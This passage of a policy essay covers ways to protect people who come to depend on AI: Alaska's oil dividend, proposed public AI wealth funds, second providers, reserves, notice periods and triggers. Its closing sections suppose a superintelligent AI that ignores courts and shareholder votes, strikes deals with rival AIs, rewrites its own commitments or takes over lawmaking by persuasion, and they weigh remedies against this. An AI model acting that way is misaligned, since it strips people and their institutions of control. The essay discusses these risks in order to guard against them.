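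A state senator and two former legislators sued. In 2017 the Alaska Supreme Court ruled against them, holding that the legislature must approve the dividend each year like other spending and that the governor can veto it. The dividend now competes with schools and roads for money in every budget. It was $1,114 in 2021 and $3,284, including an energy payment, in 2022, an election year. In 2023 it fell to $1,312 (Fortune, 2024). Mike Dunleavy won the governorship in 2018 after promising to restore the old formula, but the legislature has not gone back to it.

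Voters who care deeply about a payment can still lose half of it in one summer, but they have kept the other half, and the fund has grown to more than $80 billion. The rule that only voters could change survived the crisis and the rule that politicians could change did not, so an AI dividend would be safer in a constitution. A percentage of a fund's value would be better than a fixed sum, which might leave the government unable to pay for hospitals in a bad year.

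### Owning a share of the AI

OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (April 2026) proposes, as a starting point for discussion, a Public Wealth Fund that would invest in AI companies and other businesses that use AI, and could pay the returns to every citizen. Gardels notes in *OpenAI Proposes A ‘Social Contract’ For The Intelligence Age* that the company did not specify where the starting money would come from.

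Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has separately suggested a yearly tax on highly valued companies, as Gardels also reports. Each company would hand the fund shares worth 2.5% of its market value. If a company paid in new shares and the fund never sold any, then after n years the fund would own

1 − 1/1.025ⁿ

of the company. That comes to 22% after ten years and half after 28.

A June 2026 bill from Senator Bernie Sanders would give the public half of the largest AI companies through a one-time 50% tax on their stock, payable in shares, according to his office's press release, *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*. The tax would apply to companies with more than $200 million in annual sales (Munis, 2026, *‘Make AI work for ordinary people’*). A seven-person commission, nominated by the president and confirmed by the Senate, would vote the shares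 and could block decisions that hurt the public. Paying out 5% of the fund each year would come to $350 billion, or just over $1,000 per American.

The bill had no other official cosponsors and is unlikely to pass. Altman told Sanders that he supports public equity but not a 50% stake. The payments are also doubtful, because OpenAI and Anthropic were not profitable, and a company without profits can't easily pay a 5% dividend. If the fund sold shares to raise the money, it would give up votes. Sanders's office says the companies would bear any losses. The government would have paid nothing for its shares, but if they halved in value, so would a 5% payment, which would hurt families who had come to rely on it.

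Futurism criticises OpenAI's version of the fund for tying people's welfare to the technology industry's booms and busts. Spreading the fund's investments widely would reduce that risk. Alaska's budget shrank just as oil workers were losing their jobs, whereas an AI fund would pay most when people most needed the money, if AI companies made their profits by replacing workers. The fund would lose this advantage if competition forced the companies to pass the savings on to customers.

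The Trump administration has also discussed public stakes. Under the plan Quartz describes, AI companies would donate shares to a fund that paid Americans directly. *Trump advisers weigh structure of AI stakes* (Mueller, 2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent preferred to put the equity into Trump Accounts (investment accounts for children), while Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick preferred a sovereign wealth fund. PYMNTS notes that the earnings might go into the general Treasury, where Congress would have to approve each payment. That would make the payments vulnerable, as Alaska's dividend was.

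Personal accounts are harder for a government to take back than a yearly payment. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* recommends making more people eligible for existing accounts, which can now hold only index funds, and letting the accounts hold stakes in AI companies. But people can sell what they own. In 1992 Russia began giving its citizens vouchers to exchange for shares in state companies. Many sold theirs for quick cash, and a few buyers ended up with much of the country's industry. A collective fund prevents this, but whoever runs it controls the shareholder votes.

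Public ownership could also make governments reluctant to regulate. In *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, Zuckerman suggests that AI companies may be seeking insurance against regulation. A government that owned half of a company and had promised voters a cheque from its profits would lose money by closing an unsafe data centre.

All of these plans would pay Americans. In *A Piece of the Machine*, the British MP Liam Byrne (2026) wants a National AI Dividend Fund for the United Kingdom. But to pay such a dividend, a country with no large AI companies would have to buy foreign shares or tax the use of foreign AI.

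In 2024 Altman also suggested giving everyone a share of a future model's computing power instead of money, which they could use, sell or donate. Semafor's *Elon Musk wants to give everyone “universal high income”* calls this idea "Universal Basic Compute". An owner could put an AI to work on her own project even if the government disapproved. The share's value as income is less certain, because if the price of computing halved every two years, the same share would sell for about 3% as much after ten years. If the provider could cancel the share or refuse to run her program, she would own very little. For the share to serve as a fallback, she would have to be able to use it on another company's machines.

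### Paying for a second provider

In 2014 NASA hired two companies to fly astronauts to the International Space Station, agreeing to pay up to $4.2 billion to Boeing and $2.6 billion to SpaceX. It could have saved money by choosing one. Ten years later Boeing's capsule developed faults while carrying two astronauts to the station. NASA brought the capsule back empty, and the astronauts came home on a SpaceX capsule.

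Since January 2025, the European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act has required banks to prepare for such failures. They must keep a register of their technology suppliers, consider whether they rely too heavily on any one, and plan how to leave those that support critical work. Regulators can also designate a supplier as critical and inspect it directly.

A similar rule for AI might require a hospital to show every year that it could move to another model within three days. The hospital would need to keep its records in a form that both models could read, and its staff would have to rehearse the change. Providers would also need spare capacity, which would add to the cost. To cope with the loss of any one, n equal providers together need n/(n − 1) times the capacity that people normally use, so two providers need 100% extra and five need 25%. They could use the spare machines for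 work that can be interrupted, such as research simulations.

A second provider would protect the hospital's patients from a failure and give the hospital some leverage over prices. It wouldn't help if one company owned both providers or both models had the same fault. The country might also have to pay to keep a slightly worse provider in business, because once everyone had chosen the best one, there would be no other to switch to.

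### Reserves and retired workers

Oil-importing members of the International Energy Agency must hold stocks equal to at least 90 days of net imports. Western governments founded the agency in 1974, after Arab oil producers cut off supplies to countries that supported Israel. A country with these stocks can refuse such pressure for three months, so a reserve adds to its bargaining power as well as its resilience.

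People can store a copy of an AI model to answer next year's medical questions, since they can't stockpile the answers. A useful AI reserve would include several models, the machines and spare parts to run them, and electricity that doesn't depend on the main provider. The models would need regular updates and tests. Storing more copies also gives thieves more chances to steal one, which is a serious risk if the model could help someone make a weapon.

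People have to restore the supply before such a reserve runs out. In 2019, hackers locked the computers of Norsk Hydro, a Norwegian aluminium company. Its workers switched production lines to manual control and worked from paper, and retired employees came back to help. The company recovered partly because these retirees were still alive and remembered the old way of running the plants.

The US Naval Academy stopped teaching navigation by the stars in the late 1990s, when satellite positioning seemed to have replaced it. It brought the lessons back in 2015 because an enemy might disable the satellites. The academy could do this easily because some people still knew the subject.

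Keeping people able to run essential services without AI is cheap while they use related skills at work. Suppose a country needs 20,000 people who can run its power, water and hospitals this way, each on a salary of $80,000 a year. If they already work in those services and spend a tenth of their time on drills, the drills cost $160 million a year. If AI has taken over their jobs, the country has to pay their whole salaries, or $1.6 billion a year. That is a modest sum for a rich country, but a finance minister might find it hard to defend after twenty years without a failure.

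### Notice, phasing and triggers

A provider may have good reasons to end or change what it supplies, but it should give people at least as much notice as they need to replace it. If a town would need 18 months to train its own ambulance dispatchers, three months' notice would leave it without a proper service for 15 months.

A company that suddenly goes bankrupt can't give notice. Software customers sometimes prepare for this with escrow, in which the supplier deposits its code with a third party, who releases it to them if the supplier fails. An AI company could do the same with its models and set aside money to run them for a year.

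Phasing out support gradually helps when people have something to move to. A payment that shrinks by a tenth each year gives a worker time to retrain for a job that exists, but if no employer wants her, it only spreads the loss over ten years. A provider could instead tie each stage of its withdrawal to results, handing over the next district only after the new service has run the previous one alone for a month.

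Governments can also agree in advance on what will trigger a policy change. Anthropic ties its recommendations to three levels of US unemployment. At about 5%, it recommends expanding capital accounts and paying for retraining, and at 10%, it recommends adding to unemployment insurance. If unemployment rose far beyond past levels, it would consider a basic income, sovereign wealth funds or shared equity. OpenAI wants some safety nets to start automatically, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI calls for robot taxes, a public wealth fund* (2026).

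People can negotiate automatic triggers while employers and governments still need their work. But a trigger tied to the unemployment rate could fail, because the rate leaves out people who have stopped looking for a job and could stay low while many lost their livelihoods. For this reason, Anthropic advises governments to watch wages and workforce participation as well. Triggers also need some protection from the officials they bind, who may prefer to decide each year, as the managers of the elk refuge now propose to do.

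### Whether a provider must keep going

In *Just Fodder* (2022), the philosopher Josh Milburn argues that people who make animals dependent on them acquire a duty to keep feeding them. Someone who takes in a dog cuts it off from other sources of food, and so owes it meals. A starving fox may need food just as badly, but it has no such claim on that person.

By this reasoning, an AI company that took over a town's work and let the residents' skills lapse would owe them continued support, even if everything it had given them was a gift. Someone who feeds chickadees that can manage without her feeder would owe them much less. The company's duty would be strongest towards children who grew up with its help and never chose it.

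The argument could discourage people from helping at all. Some scientists have suggested dropping food to polar bears that would otherwise starve because melting sea ice keeps them from hunting seals. A week of feeding could become several months every year, and a sponsor might then find it too expensive and stop. If starting creates a duty to continue indefinitely, cautious donors will let the bears starve. Since the donors didn't melt the ice, it seems fairer to place most of the duty on whoever did. It also seems fairer to make companies that profit from replacing workers responsible for supporting them before the charities that feed them afterwards.

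A provider might also meet this duty by restoring what people lost, rather than supplying them forever. For example, it could pay for training and a second supplier before it leaves. People who want to run their own lives may prefer this. But if nobody will buy their work, the provider can't restore what they lost and still has a duty to support them.

Courts have sometimes enforced a duty like this. In 1891 Katie Scothorn's grandfather gave her a written promise of $2,000 with interest, telling her that none of his other grandchildren worked and she didn't have to either. She left her job as a bookkeeper. After he died, his executor refused to pay what remained. The Nebraska Supreme Court ruled in 1898 that the estate had to pay her because she had relied on the promise when she gave up her job.

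### If no institution can restrain the AI

Suppose one AI is far more capable than any court, army or company. If it stopped delivering food, a judge could order it to resume, but that would matter only if the AI cared about court orders. The public could own every share in the company that built it and still be unable to make it comply with a shareholder vote. Several such AIs might restrain one another, as rival states do, but they might also make a deal, and people would have little to offer any of them in return for its support.

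Stored supplies and skills protect people best, because they work without the AI's cooperation. They would help people survive if the AI lost interest in humanity, but not if it wanted their farmland. People would still have legal rights, but could exercise them only as long as the AI chose to respect them.

One reply is to fix the AI's commitments early, while people can still test and retrain it. Developers could try to build an AI that treats people's entitlements as something it has no authority to change. The survival of the Alaska Permanent Fund's principal shows that an early commitment can outlast strong temptation to break it. But Alaskan politicians needed voters' consent to break theirs, and a superintelligence might be able to rewrite its commitments alone. Permanent commitments can also preserve mistakes. If the AI had promised everyone a room and three meals a day, it could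 keep that promise while people lost everything else they valued. A promise to let people revise the terms would be safer, though they would still need some way to know that the AI would keep it.

AI systems could also uphold the law themselves. The legal scholar Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues argued in 2025 that developers should design AI agents to refuse illegal actions, even when the people they work for order them. That would preserve a protection people now get from soldiers and officials who refuse such orders, and it would protect them from an AI's owners as well as from the AI. It would not prevent legal harm, such as Walker's cut to the dividend or the officials' decision to stop Nestor's pension. People would also need to keep control of lawmaking, which an AI that could persuade almost any legislator might take from them without breaking a rule.

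The remaining reply is Sparrow's conclusion that such an AI should not be built. People would then not have to judge the goodwill of something they could not stop. They might wait longer for cures that only a superintelligence could find. Every country able to build one would also have to agree to hold back, probably under inspections that each could trust, because a country that held back alone would give up the benefits and still be at the mercy of an AI that someone else had built. If the agreement held, people could keep using weaker systems, which courts could still order someone to switch off.
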